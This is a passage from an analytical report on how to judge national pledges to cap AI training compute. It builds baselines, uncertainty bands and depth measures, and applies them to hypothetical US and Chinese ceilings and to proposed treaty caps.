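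An assessor can use a policy-inclusive baseline, which assumes that the controls in force at signing will continue, or a policy-free baseline, which estimates what would happen without them. Suppose China's largest run at signing used 10²⁵ FLOP, and its government promised to keep every run at or below 2.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP for three years. The policy-free line in the table uses the growth rate that Epoch measured outside China.

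| Baseline | Growth a year | Largest run after three years (FLOP) | Cut under the limit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Policy-inclusive, preferred fit | 2.9× | 2.4 × 10²⁶ | none |
| Policy-inclusive, lowest-BIC fit | 3.5× | 4.3 × 10²⁶ | 42% |
| Policy-free | 4.8× | 1.1 × 10²⁷ | 77% |

The case for including the controls in the baseline is that they would have existed with or without the pledge. If the baseline left them out, reviewers would credit Beijing with a 77 percent cut that Washington might have imposed on its own.

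There is a good argument for the policy-free baseline when the controls are part of a bargain. If Washington offered to lift them in exchange for the pledge, Chinese runs could grow much faster, and the limit of 2.5 × 10²⁶ might then require real sacrifice. Only a baseline without the controls can show how large that sacrifice would be. China could also object that a policy-inclusive baseline lets a rival erase the credit China gets for its pledge, because each new restriction lowers the baseline and makes the same pledge look like a smaller cut.

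Neither line is easy to estimate from past data. Fitting the policy-free line to Chinese models from before October 2022 could overstate growth, because many of them date from the period when language models were growing quickly from a low base. The best-fitting bend in China's trend is in October 2021, a year before the first controls, so the controls may not have caused the slowdown. Using the 4.8× rate from other countries assumes that Chinese developers would have had similar funding, but Epoch AI reports that China's six leading AI firms earn about 10 percent of the combined AI revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic. The policy-free line in the table is therefore closer to an upper limit than a central estimate.

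A line fitted to Chinese models after 2022 has a different weakness, because it assumes foreign pressure will stay as strong as it was in those years. Epoch made its fit in January 2025, before the restrictions on renting. If these now slow Chinese training, the largest run will fall below that line and China will get credit for a slowdown caused by an American rule. A policy-inclusive baseline has to reflect the controls in force on the day the pledge is signed, including how many chips smugglers still get past them.

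Publishing both baselines lets readers see how much of the apparent cut depends on the controls. Credit for restraint should be based on the policy-inclusive baseline, since that is the comparison reviewers need. The gap between the baselines in the example, about 4.5-fold after three years, is at most a rough measure of the controls' effect, because it also reflects every other disadvantage Chinese developers have.

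### Existing law and company plans

The baseline should also include a government's earlier policies, even those adopted for reasons unrelated to AI risk. AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026) reports that about 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong because Beijing was reluctant to rely more on American technology. Their combined compute equals about a third of what ChinaTalk estimates was in mainland China. Running together for 100 days, they could in theory train a model with 1.5 × 10²⁷ FLOP, three times the compute used to train Grok 4.

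If Beijing signed a pledge and counted the chips it already keeps out as its contribution, it would be claiming credit for its existing industrial policy. A promise never to admit those chips could add something, but only if Beijing would otherwise have let them in later. That is plausible, because Chinese technology companies want the chips and demand for computing power is growing.

Foreign law can also make a government's promise empty. The new American rule also requires licences for advanced AI chips going to Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil, with an exception for companies with American headquarters. If Malaysia now promised to keep out large clusters for Chinese customers, Washington might have kept them out anyway. An assessor would need to know how many licences the United States was likely to grant.

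A law's effect on the baseline depends on how developers respond to it. The EU AI Act places extra duties on developers whose models exceed 10²⁵ FLOP of training compute, but it does not forbid larger runs. The Act should lower a European baseline only if there is evidence that developers are staying below the threshold or training fewer large models because of it.

Company plans are useful when they describe chips and buildings that already exist or are on order. OpenAI has forecast that its data-centre capacity will reach the "low double-digit" gigawatts in 2027, up from 1.9 at the end of 2025. Epoch AI calculates that if this means 12 gigawatts, OpenAI's power capacity would grow about 2.5× a year, compared with 3× before. This is some evidence of a slowdown, although newer chips do more computation per watt. But a company may publish an ambitious forecast to attract investors, so the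 assessor should check it against signed contracts and construction.

Epoch AI projects that capacity at Huawei's Horinger site will grow from 81,000 to 141,000 H100-equivalents by early 2028, based on satellite images, cooling equipment and company disclosures. A baseline can include that expansion, but it should leave out a reported second phase of up to 50 buildings, which is still unconfirmed.

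## Draw the uncertainty band

Even after an assessor allows for supply limits and existing policies, the baseline is a single line, and without the pledge the country might have ended up well above or below it. The uncertainty band is the range around the baseline that plausibly contains the true no-pledge level. Suppose a pledge requires a country to stay 60 percent below the baseline. If the true no-pledge level could easily be a fifth of the baseline, the pledge may require no cut at all.

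Because compute grows by multiplication, errors are easiest to state as factors. An error of "a factor of 3 either way" means the true value lies between a third of the estimate and three times the estimate.

### Where the errors come from

The compute estimate for a single model is often wrong by a large factor. Epoch AI labels its estimates by confidence and treats each label's error range as a 90 percent interval. The ranges run from a factor of 3 either way for "confident" estimates to a factor of about 31 for "speculative" ones. An estimate still counts as confident if the only unknown is how much of the chips' peak speed the developer achieved, because large language-model runs usually achieve 30 to 50 percent. The GPT-4 estimate is speculative because Epoch had to work out the hardware and the length of the run from second-hand reports.

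A recent disclosure shows how far off an informed guess can be. In *backslashN's Shortform*, on the forum LessWrong, backslashN (2026) pointed to a statement by Anthropic that most of the Claude models it released in 2026 took no more than 10²⁶ FLOP, including post-training. Another user, Vladimir Nesov, had estimated about 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP for Anthropic's Opus 4 models, and then lowered that to about a quarter. Part of the error may come from the number format, because chips like the H100 perform twice as many operations a second in 8-bit arithmetic as in 16-bit, and outsiders often don't know which format a developer used.

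An error in the starting level shifts the baseline by the same factor in every year. A government can remove most of this error by having its developers report their largest training run.

Uncertainty in the fitted slope adds an error that grows with time. For frontier language models, Epoch AI gives a 90 percent interval of 4× to 6× growth a year. That interval assumes the analyst has chosen the right shape of curve, and a wrong choice adds a separate error. For the top 10 language models, Epoch AI found that a line with a bend in 2020 gives recent growth of 5.0× a year, and a line that can also jump gives 6.7×. The two fit almost equally well, with BIC scores of 136.3 and 135.7, but over three years they imply 128-fold and 298-fold growth. For all notable models, a curve whose growth rate keeps rising scored only 2.7 points worse than a straight line, and Epoch could not rule out an acceleration.

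Changing the attribution rule can double a country's total, as ChinaTalk's estimates for China showed. But the assessor chooses the rule, so the band should not include this variation. If several rules are defensible, the assessor should draw a separate band for each.

The largest error usually comes from growth departing from its past trend. For example, if training runs stop getting longer, the largest run after three years will be 2.7 times smaller than a 5× trend predicts. Nobody can estimate this kind of error from the scatter of past models.

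### The average trend and the next record

Most published intervals describe uncertainty in the average trend. But a pledge limits actual training runs, and a single run can be far from the average even when analysts know the average well. The band therefore has to be a prediction interval, which gives the range where the next large run is likely to fall.

The ten record-setting models from GPT-3 to Grok 4 show the difference. The half-widths of the two 90 percent intervals, in powers of ten, are:

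Average trend: 1.86 × s × √(1/n + (t − m)² ÷ S)

Next record: 1.86 × s × √(1 + 1/n + (t − m)² ÷ S)

Here n is the number of models, t is the date of the projection, and m is the models' average release date (January 2023). S measures how widely the release dates are spread (23.7), and s is the typical distance of a model from the line (0.25 powers of ten, or a factor of 1.8). The standard multiplier for a 90 percent interval with so few models is 1.86.

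| Date | Fitted line (FLOP) | Interval for the average trend | Interval for a record set on that date |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| July 2026 | 2.3 × 10²⁷ | 1.0 × 10²⁷ – 5.4 × 10²⁷ | 6 × 10²⁶ – 9 × 10²⁷ |
| July 2027 | 1.1 × 10²⁸ | 3.9 × 10²⁷ – 3.2 × 10²⁸ | 2.5 × 10²⁷ – 5 × 10²⁸ |
| July 2028 | 5.4 × 10²⁸ | 1.5 × 10²⁸ – 1.9 × 10²⁹ | 1.0 × 10²⁸ – 2.8 × 10²⁹ |

The formulas differ only in the extra 1, which represents the scatter of a single model around the trend. With hundreds of models, the interval for the average trend would become very narrow, but the interval for the next record would never shrink below a factor of about 2.6 in either direction.

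OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra offers a rough test of the two intervals. Michael Parekh (2026), in *AI Loops 101 (Part 3)*, cites a New York Times figure of nearly 10²⁷ operations for its training. For mid-October 2026, when the newspaper published its figures, the fitted line gives 3.6 × 10²⁷. The interval for the average trend goes down only to 1.5 × 10²⁷, so an assessor using it would have concluded that something had held OpenAI back. The interval for a record goes down to about 9 × 10²⁶, so GPT-6 Astra falls near the bottom of the expected range.

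Even this wider interval applies only to a record on the day a developer sets it. If the latest record is 15 months old, the trend line has since risen 7.5-fold at a growth rate of 5× a year. An assessor who reviews a pledge on a fixed date has to extend the band downward to allow for the time since the last record.

### How errors compound

An error in the growth rate compounds every year. Epoch AI's interval is 4× to 6× per year, and growth at 6× gives almost eight times as much compute after five years as growth at 4×. The last two rows of the table use an interval that Epoch fitted only to notable models released between February 2022 and May 2024.

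| Growth a year | After 1 year | After 2 years | After 3 years | After 5 years |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 4× | 4 | 16 | 64 | 1,024 |
| 5× | 5 | 25 | 125 | 3,125 |
| 6× | 6 | 36 | 216 | 7,776 |
| 1.5× | 1.5 | 2.3 | 3.4 | 7.6 |
| 11.8× | 11.8 | 139 | 1,643 | about 230,000 |

A range of threefold to 1,600-fold growth over three years is too wide to be useful as a baseline. Fitting the trend to all notable models since 2010 narrows the range to between 51-fold and 97-fold, but this assumes that data from the early 2010s are still relevant to current growth. An assessor who suspects that the trend has recently changed must either use a very wide band or risk relying on outdated data.

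### Combining the errors

The simplest way to combine the errors is to multiply them, but that assumes every error is large and in the same direction. Independent errors partly cancel out. If w₁, w₂ and so on are their half-widths in powers of ten, the combined half-width is approximately:

w = √(w₁² + w₂² + w₃² + …)

The next table applies this to a country near the frontier, three years after signing. The last factor is a judgement, close in size to the effect of training runs no longer getting longer and to the 3.5-fold error in Epoch's test of the 2020 frontier trend against GPT-4.

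| Source of error | Factor either way after three years | Does it grow with time? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Estimate of the starting run ("confident") | 3 | No |
| Scatter of records around the line | 2.6 | No |
| Fitted slope | 1.8 | Yes |
| Choice of curve | 2 | Yes |
| Changes in future growth | 3 | Yes |

Multiplying the factors gives 84, but treating them as independent gives about 7.7. If the baseline for the third year is 1.25 × 10²⁸ FLOP, a factor of 7.7 either way gives a band from about 1.6 × 10²⁷ to 9.6 × 10²⁸ FLOP.

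A simulation can also produce the band, without assuming that the errors are symmetrical. In each round, the computer draws a starting level, a curve, a growth rate and a date on which growth might slow. It projects the largest run from these values, adds the scatter of a single record, and caps the result at the supply ceiling. After several thousand rounds, the assessor takes the 5th and 95th percentiles of each year's results as the edges of the band. The ceiling has to apply within each round because it lowers only the high results, which makes the band narrower above the baseline than below it.

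The simulation also has to account for the many errors that affect several countries at once. A worldwide chip shortage would slow training everywhere, and a wrong assumption about chip utilisation would skew estimates for American and Chinese models in the same direction. The simulation should therefore draw these shared values once per round and use them for every country, but draw national factors, such as domestic chip production, separately for each country.

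Suppose five countries have made pledges, each with a band of a factor of 5 either way, and reviewers want the average depth. If the errors were independent, the band for the average (the geometric mean) would narrow to a factor of about 2. If all five countries share the same error, the band stays at a factor of 5, and a global slowdown would make all five pledges look deep at once. When reviewers compare two countries, wrongly assuming independence makes the band too wide instead of too narrow. It would give a band of almost a factor of 10 for the ratio of the two countries' compute, but a fully shared error would cancel out of that ratio.

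### Models built from drivers

An assessor can also split growth into its causes and project each one. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) calculates the largest training run from the cost of the computing cluster, the computing power a dollar buys and the length of the run. In its median scenario, these grow by about 3×, 1.3× and 1.13× a year, which multiply to 4.4×, close to the historical rate of 4.6× that Epoch used.

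The model then estimates how many other models developers will train, and how large they will be compared with the biggest one. It uses the number of notable models a year, the number with more than a tenth of the largest run's compute, and the historical spread of model sizes. Epoch produced three scenarios for 2030:

| Scenario | Cost of the largest cluster | Notable models a year | Models near the largest run | Total models above 10²⁶ FLOP |
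| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Conservative | $30 billion | 68 | 3 | 61 |
| Median | $200 billion | 162 | 11 | 235 |
| Aggressive | $1 trillion | 310 | 56 | 528 |

The range from 61 to 528 is not a probability interval, because Epoch did not assign probabilities to its scenarios. Epoch gave each scenario an 80 percent interval, but those intervals cover only uncertainty in hardware price-performance, run length and the spread of model sizes. Investment and the number of models vary between scenarios.

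Using drivers lets analysts check whether a projection is physically possible, whereas a line fitted to past training runs would continue upward regardless. Epoch added up the electricity that all the projected training runs would need and found the 2030 totals too high. It then lowered the cost of the largest cluster by a third from about $300 billion in the median scenario, and by half from about $2 trillion in the aggressive one.

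The median scenario is weaker support for the trend than it seems, though. Epoch derived its investment growth from the compute trend and the trends in the other two drivers, rather than measuring it directly, so that the scenario would continue the old trend. The model's historical tests also extrapolated training compute directly instead of projecting the drivers. When the tests used data up to 2022, the predicted numbers of new models in 2024 were off by five on average across four compute thresholds. With data up to 2019, they were off by 8.5. These tests provide some evidence about extrapolation, but very little about whether analysts can forecast investment.

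Investment is the hardest driver to forecast. Epoch AI's high and low extremes for investment in 2030 differ by a factor of about 300, compared with 3 to 10 for hardware efficiency and training time. That range is hard to reconcile with the scenarios, whose largest clusters differ in cost by a factor of only 33. Investment so far shows little sign of the plateau in the conservative scenario. *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* reports that Anthropic spent $433 million on compute in 2023 and was spending almost $40 billion a year by the third quarter of 2026, though these figures cover all of its computing, not just its largest cluster.

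Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, started from total compute. They assumed compute for all AI work would grow about 4.1× a year. This average gives a 3.4× forecast three times the weight of the 6.3× growth in total training compute from 2017 to 2023, a weighting they called subjective. They assigned 40 percent of the total to training released models in 2025 and 2026, and 30 percent in 2027 and 2028.

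Kumar and Manning ran the simulation 1,000 times. In it, the largest run received a random share of each year's training compute, mostly between 5 and 50 percent, and other models shared the rest according to past patterns. The table gives the median number of models above each threshold by the end of the year, with the 90 percent interval in brackets.

| Threshold | 2025 | 2026 | 2027 | 2028 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
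| 10²⁵ FLOP | 45 (32–64) | 77 (51–119) | 117 (76–201) | 165 (103–306) |
| 10²⁶ FLOP | 7 (3–11) | 24 (12–38) | 47 (27–81) | 81 (45–148) |
| 10²⁷ FLOP | 0 (0–0) | 2 (0–5) | 10 (1–20) | 27 (9–56) |
| 10²⁸ FLOP | 0 (0–0) | 0 (0–0) | 0 (0–0) | 3 (0–8) |
| 10²⁹ FLOP | 0 (0–0) | 0 (0–0) | 0 (0–0) | 0 (0–0) |

These numbers conflict with the simple trend. A line that starts from Grok 4 and grows 5× a year passes 10²⁷ FLOP in December 2025 and 10²⁸ in May 2027. Kumar and Manning's intervals include no model above 10²⁷ by the end of 2025 and none above 10²⁸ by the end of 2027. The figure for GPT-6 Astra fits their forecast better, but one newspaper estimate isn't enough to show which is right.

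Kumar and Manning's intervals may still be too narrow. They checked the method against the years 2020 to 2023, and every observed count fell inside the 90 percent interval. But they had set the method's values using data from 2017 to 2023, so this was not an independent test. The intervals also leave out the uncertainty from models missing from Epoch's database.

Forecasting questions can add human judgement, but they still depend on uncertain compute estimates. The RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Will a U.S. or non-U.S. entity train an artificial intelligence model* (2025) asks whether developers will train a model with at least 10²⁷ FLOP before June 2027. If the developer publishes no figure, the question is resolved using Epoch's estimate, regardless of its confidence label. A speculative estimate just above the threshold would count as a yes, even though the true figure could be far below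 it.

### How many years ahead the band is useful

The width of the band matters only relative to the growth a pledge might prevent. The next table extends the earlier example to other years, assuming that errors in the slope, the curve and future growth increase steadily. The last column leaves out the starting error, as if the government had reported its largest run accurately.

| Years after signing | Growth at 5× a year | Band, estimated start (factor either way) | Band, reported start (factor either way) |
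| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 5 | 4.6 | 2.9 |
| 2 | 25 | 5.7 | 3.8 |
| 3 | 125 | 7.7 | 5.6 |
| 5 | 3,125 | 16 | 13 |

After one year, the band is almost as large as the expected growth, so an assessor working from outside estimates could barely distinguish a complete freeze from ordinary development. After two or three years, expected growth is much larger than the band. Waiting even longer would extend this trend in the table and make a freeze still easier to recognise, but only if growth changes gradually.

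The error in OpenAI's 2018 trend was about at the edge of the two-year band for GPT-3, two years after publication, but its eightyfold error for GPT-4 was far outside the five-year band. Kumar and Manning's forecast also suggests a limit on how far ahead a trend is useful. Their intervals for the end of 2028, less than four years after they made the forecast, place the largest run anywhere from 10²⁷ to 10²⁹ FLOP.

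A band for a country near the frontier is therefore useful for about three years, and the second and third years are the most informative. For a country with fewer documented runs, two years is a safer limit. For later years, an assessor should publish separate scenarios, such as continued investment or a financial crash, because a single band would be either too wide to use or much too narrow.

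## Test a pledge against the baseline

A pledge to keep a country's largest training run under a ceiling is empty if the ceiling is above the baseline's uncertainty band, because the country would almost certainly have stayed under it anyway. Keeping the pledge requires restraint if the ceiling is below the band. If the ceiling is inside the band, an assessor cannot tell whether the pledge requires restraint. The comparison should use the band at the pledge's deadline. A growing baseline is highest then, so a ceiling that does not restrict the country by that date will not have restricted it earlier.

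With a 90 percent band, the level a country would have reached without the pledge will be above the upper edge about one time in twenty. An assessor who calls a pledge empty will therefore sometimes be wrong, because growth would have exceeded the ceiling. A loose ceiling has a little value as insurance against unexpectedly fast growth, but a government should not get credit for restraint that it will probably never have to exercise.

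When a pledge does require restraint, there are two useful ways to state its depth:

ratio = baseline ÷ pledged level

time = ln(baseline ÷ pledged level) ÷ ln(g)

The time is the number of years it takes to grow from the pledged level to the baseline at rate g. The second state in the opening example had a baseline of 1.25 × 10²⁸ FLOP after three years and a limit of 10²⁷ FLOP. The ratio is 12.5 and the time is 1.57 years, or about 19 months. This matches the earlier calculation that the trend passed the limit 17 months into the 36-month pledge.

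Time is the better measure for comparing countries whose compute grows at different rates. A tenfold cut in compute sets a country back 17 months if its compute grows 5× a year, but 26 months if it grows 2.9× a year. Epoch AI made the same conversion in January 2025, when it estimated that Chinese models would need about two years to reach the compute level of models elsewhere if they grew 2.9× a year, or 1.5 years at 3.5×.

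### American ceilings for the end of 2027

Suppose the United States promised that no American developer would exceed a certain amount of compute in a single run before the end of 2027. The last well-supported point on the trend is Grok 4, at 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP in July 2025, and Epoch AI gives a 90 percent interval of 4× to 6× a year for growth. About 2.47 years separate the two dates:

5 × 10²⁶ × 4^2.47 ≈ 1.5 × 10²⁸ FLOP

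5 × 10²⁶ × 6^2.47 ≈ 4.2 × 10²⁸ FLOP

At 5× a year, the baseline is 2.7 × 10²⁸. The table tests three hypothetical ceilings against this range.

| Ceiling (FLOP) | Baseline ÷ ceiling | Depth in time | Verdict |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10²⁹ | 0.27 | None, with about 10 months to spare | Empty |
| 2 × 10²⁸ | 1.3 | 2 months | Undecided |
| 10²⁷ | 27 | 2 years | Requires restraint |

For the lowest ceiling, the ratio rises from 15 at 4× growth a year to 42 at 6×, but the depth in time is about two years in both cases. The ceiling is only twice Grok 4's compute, so the baseline passes it within six months at any of these growth rates.

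The range of 1.5 × 10²⁸ to 4.2 × 10²⁸ reflects only error in the slope. The full band for this date extends by a factor of about 6.5 in either direction, from roughly 4 × 10²⁷ to 1.7 × 10²⁹. The 10²⁷ ceiling is still below the band, but the 10²⁹ ceiling is now inside it. The middle ceiling is well inside the band, and if the errors are normally distributed on the logarithmic scale, there is about a 60 percent chance that it would restrict anyone.

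Chip supply restores the original verdict that the 10²⁹ pledge is empty, because it makes a single run on this scale very unlikely. Even a run of 8.6 months, Epoch AI's central estimate for the longest sensible training time, would need about 15 million H100-equivalents running at 30 percent of peak speed. To end in December 2027, that run would have to start in April, when 15 million would be nearly a fifth of the world's stock, assuming the stock keeps tripling every year. Meta's Hyperion, which Epoch lists as more than twice the size of today's largest data centre once it expands, should have 3.7 million by January 2028.

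A newer starting point would change the results more than a better growth rate would. The New York Times figure for GPT-6 Astra, nearly 10²⁷ operations, dates from October 2026. Growth of 4× to 6× a year from there gives only 5 × 10²⁷ to 9 × 10²⁷ by the end of 2027. If the growth rate were the only source of error, the 2 × 10²⁸ ceiling would require no restraint, but it could still require some because the full uncertainty range extends to about 3 × 10²⁸. The 10²⁷ ceiling would still require restraint, but it would hold compute about 14 months behind the trend instead of two years.

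### The same ceiling for China

The growth rate for China is at least based on a published fit. The starting level is harder to establish, because nobody has shown which Chinese training run was the largest at any recent date. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, put DeepSeek-R1, from January 2025, at about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, which agrees with Epoch's estimate, but a Chinese developer may have trained a larger model.

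Epoch's estimate of the lag gives a rough check. A lag of two years at 2.9× growth a year is a gap of about 8.4-fold, and 1.5 years at 3.5× is about 6.5-fold. The largest known training run outside China in January 2025 was Gemini 1.0 Ultra's, at 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Dividing that by the two gaps gives 6 × 10²⁴ to 8 × 10²⁴ FLOP for China's largest run. This is approximate because the lag describes the top 10 models rather than the largest one, but 10²⁵ seems a reasonable high estimate.

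| Starting level, January 2025 | End of 2027 at 2.9× | At 3.5× | At 4.8× |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP (DeepSeek-R1) | 9.8 × 10²⁵ | 1.7 × 10²⁶ | 4.4 × 10²⁶ |
| 10²⁵ FLOP (high estimate) | 2.4 × 10²⁶ | 4.3 × 10²⁶ | 1.1 × 10²⁷ |

A Chinese ceiling of 10²⁷ FLOP is empty at China's own growth rates, whichever starting level is used. It becomes borderline only if China started at the high estimate and grew as fast as the rest of the world. These figures again allow only for different growth rates. A full band of a factor of 7.7 around the lowest projection reaches 7.5 × 10²⁶, just under the ceiling. The same band around any of the other projections would include the ceiling.

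Supply again suggests that the pledge is empty. A run of 10²⁷ FLOP in 100 days would take about 390,000 H100-equivalents in one place, but Epoch expects Huawei's Horinger site to have only 141,000 by early 2028. The main exception is the stock of H200 chips waiting in Hong Kong, which would be enough if Beijing let them in and gave them to one developer. A Chinese pledge of 10²⁷ FLOP is therefore empty as long as present chip policies last. If Beijing and Washington both relaxed those policies, the assessor would have to reassess the pledge.

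An identical limit of 10²⁷ FLOP would thus require the United States to give up about two years of growth and China to give up none. China could reasonably reply that the American trend is why anyone wants a limit.

### Caps in proposed treaties

Researchers and campaigners have proposed specific limits on training compute. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals for controlling AI hardware under an international agreement, four of which include such a limit. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute has the lowest, at 10²⁴ FLOP. A proposal by Al Ramiah and colleagues uses 10²⁵, and proposals by Miotti and colleagues and by Anthony Aguirre use 10²⁷. The table applies each limit to the central baselines for the end of 2027, using DeepSeek-R1 and growth of 2.9× a year for China.

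| Cap (FLOP) | United States: ratio | United States: time | China: ratio | China: time |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10²⁴ | 27,000 | 6.3 years | 98 | 4.3 years |
| 10²⁵ | 2,700 | 4.9 years | 10 | 2.1 years |
| 10²⁷ | 27 | 2.0 years | 0.1 | None |

The draft by Scher and colleagues describes a coalition led by the United States and China. Article IV would ban any training run above 10²⁴ FLOP. Developers would have to report runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP in advance and get approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site. Smaller runs would need no approval. A separate limit of 10²³ FLOP would apply to further training of models that existed before the agreement. Trends in AI training compute track a model's total compute, so they cannot test this separate limit.

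The draft counts total operations in the number format used or their 16-bit equivalent, whichever is higher, so a developer could not get under the cap by switching formats.

By the draft's estimate, between 50 and 100 models had passed 10²⁴ FLOP by mid-2025. The choice of baseline hardly matters for a cap this far below existing practice. The lower edge of the American band for the end of 2027 is about 4,000 times the cap, and a flat baseline from the day of signing would lead to the same conclusion. The cap would return the largest American run to the trend's level around September 2021, when Google released FLAN.

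Scher and colleagues expect models trained at the cap to keep getting better as methods and data improve, possibly by a lot, so the cap would not return capabilities to their 2021 level. Their treaty restricts AI research for that reason. They would have preferred to limit capabilities directly, but nobody can reliably predict a model's capabilities before training it.

The draft cites two treaties as precedents for a cap below current levels. Under the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, the naval powers scrapped dozens of large warships. Under the 1991 START treaty, the United States and the Soviet Union each agreed to give up more than four thousand warheads. START is also a warning, because Downs and colleagues questioned what Soviet forces would have looked like without the treaties of that period. A similar doubt about training compute would matter only if a country's largest runs were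 about to shrink sharply anyway.

Whether a higher cap restricts anything can depend on how training compute is counted. Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human* (2023) counts the training of a larger model towards the total of any smaller model distilled from it. Suppose China alone promised to stay below 10²⁷ FLOP under that definition, and one of its developers trained a model on the outputs of an American model that had taken 2 × 10²⁷ FLOP to train. The Chinese model would break the limit however little compute its developer used. A pledge that would restrict nothing under the ordinary count would therefore restrict distillation, which Chinese developers rely on. Reviewers would, however, have trouble proving where the training data came from.

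A state that agreed to cap training runs at 10²⁴ FLOP would be promising much more than one that agreed to 10²⁷, but outsiders would have less reason to believe it because the lower cap is harder to check. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that satellites and other methods can find most data centres of about 10,000 H100-equivalents if nobody is hiding them, and that detection becomes much harder below that size. The figure comes from a single open-source analysis, and intelligence agencies may do better. At 30 percent of peak speed, a site of that size would pass 10²⁴ FLOP in four days and 10²⁵ in 39 days, but would need almost 11 years to reach 10²⁷. Koopmanschap and Barten cannot rule out actively concealed sites of up to 100,000 H100-equivalents, which could reach 10²⁷ in about 13 months.

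### Promises to grow more slowly

A government could instead promise to slow the growth of its largest run, say to 3× a year. If the baseline grows by a factor g and the pledge allows a factor h, the depth after t years is:

ratio = (g ÷ h)ᵗ

time = t × (1 − ln h ÷ ln g)

The baseline and the pledged path start from the same training run, so an error in estimating that run's compute cancels out of the ratio between them. The narrower uncertainty band for a reported start therefore applies, which is a factor of 5.6 in either direction after three years. The next table assumes baseline growth of 5× a year.

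| Promised growth a year | Ratio after three years | Depth in time | Verdict |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 4× | 2.0 | 5 months | Undecided |
| 3× | 4.6 | 11 months | Undecided |
| 2× | 16 | 20 months | Requires restraint |
| No growth | 125 | 3 years | Requires restraint |

After three years, an assessor could distinguish a pledge from an ordinary slowdown only if it held growth below about 2.8× a year. A promise to cut growth from 5× to 3× a year may well be serious, but it would not pass this test. If chip supply is the limit and the largest training run grows only as fast as the world's chip stock, growth would be 3× a year without any pledge. For China, where the preferred fit is 2.9× a year, a promise to hold growth to 3× would require no reduction on the central estimate.

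A pledge to limit growth also has to account for compute records rising in jumps. A developer that releases one large model every 18 months and stays on a trend of 5× a year will increase its compute elevenfold with each release and not at all in between. Reviewers who measured growth from one year to the next would find a violation followed by full compliance. The pledge should therefore convert its growth rate into a compute ceiling for each year. At 3× a year from 10²⁷ FLOP, for example, the ceilings for the first three years would be 3 × 10²⁷, 9 × 10²⁷ and 2.7 × 10²⁸ FLOP.

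### Delays

A promise to postpone large training runs moves the baseline to the right. If every run starts six weeks late and the trend is 5× a year, compute on any given date is lower by:

1 − 5^(−42 ÷ 365) ≈ 17 percent

The scatter of individual records alone is a factor of 2.6 either way, so nobody could find a 17 percent change in the data. A delay would have to last about eight months to stand out from a band with a reported start if reviewers looked one year after signing, and about 13 months if they looked three years after. Even a long delay might leave no lasting trace, because chips keep arriving during a pause and a developer that uses them all in its next run could return to the old trend line.

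A recent delay of this length was a company's decision rather than a state's pledge. In late November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had delayed pre-training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve security and alignment. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) reproduces the passage in which Amodei called the delay "very substantial" for a race in which leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

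The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, put a much lower value on the delay. In the group's model, the delay pushes back the arrival of dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days (Lifland, 2026, *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*), though the group thinks the model slightly underestimates the effect. The figure is so small partly because Anthropic continued its research and development during the delay.

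The two valuations measure different things. Amodei was describing a company's position in a race, where six weeks can be a large part of a lead, while the forecast is about when dangerous AI arrives. Under a national compute baseline, the delay would have no effect on the American maximum if another American company trained the country's largest model.

The same post also values "waiting periods", during which a company may not use a much more capable new model to improve later ones. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day period as an experiment, and Amodei has proposed that the law require 60 to 90 days.

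| Measure | Delay until AI fully automates AI research | Delay until AI can automate nearly all white-collar work |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 14-day waiting period | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |
| 60- to 90-day waiting period | About 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months |

These are medians of wide distributions. The estimates for the longer period also assume, generously, that it would start in January 2027 and cover every incremental improvement to a model. If the estimates are even roughly right, they count against judging restraint by compute alone. A waiting period does not limit the size of any run, so a comparison with the compute baseline might show no change. The six-week delay would lower the trend by up to 17 percent but achieve much less.

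Documents are better evidence of a delay than a trend line is. A government could publish a training run's planned start date, the contract for the chips and the date training began. Reviewers would still have to check whether the developer was ready to start on the original date, since a company that is short of data or waiting for a new cluster loses nothing by announcing a pause.

### Duties above a compute threshold

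Many rules, such as the EU AI Act, set a compute threshold but do not forbid training runs above it. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) notes that such thresholds already appear in prominent proposals and in legislation. *Keep the Future Human* proposes that American companies register every training run above 10²⁵ FLOP.

A baseline can show that a pledge of this kind is empty. If China promised to license every training run above 10²⁷ FLOP until the end of 2027, it would probably have no licences to issue, because no run would be that large. If the threshold is below the band, the baseline shows only that the duty will apply to someone. Combined with a forecast like Kumar and Manning's, it can also suggest how many models the duty will cover.

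A government's pledge could cover a hundred models and still change nothing, if it required only safety tests that developers already carry out. Checking for this requires a different baseline, a record of what developers tested and reported before the rule. Even a demanding licensing system may not reduce compute, because developers may do the extra work and train the same models.

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) argues that rules based only on training compute will need continual adjustment, and eventually tests of what models can do. An adjustable threshold gives a government another way to make an empty promise. Suppose China raised its licensing threshold by 5× a year to keep up with the world frontier while its own largest run grew by 2.9× a year. After three years, the threshold would be about five times higher relative to that run than at the start. A pledge should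 state the rule for changing its threshold, so that an assessor can compare each year's threshold with that year's baseline.

### Promises of human control

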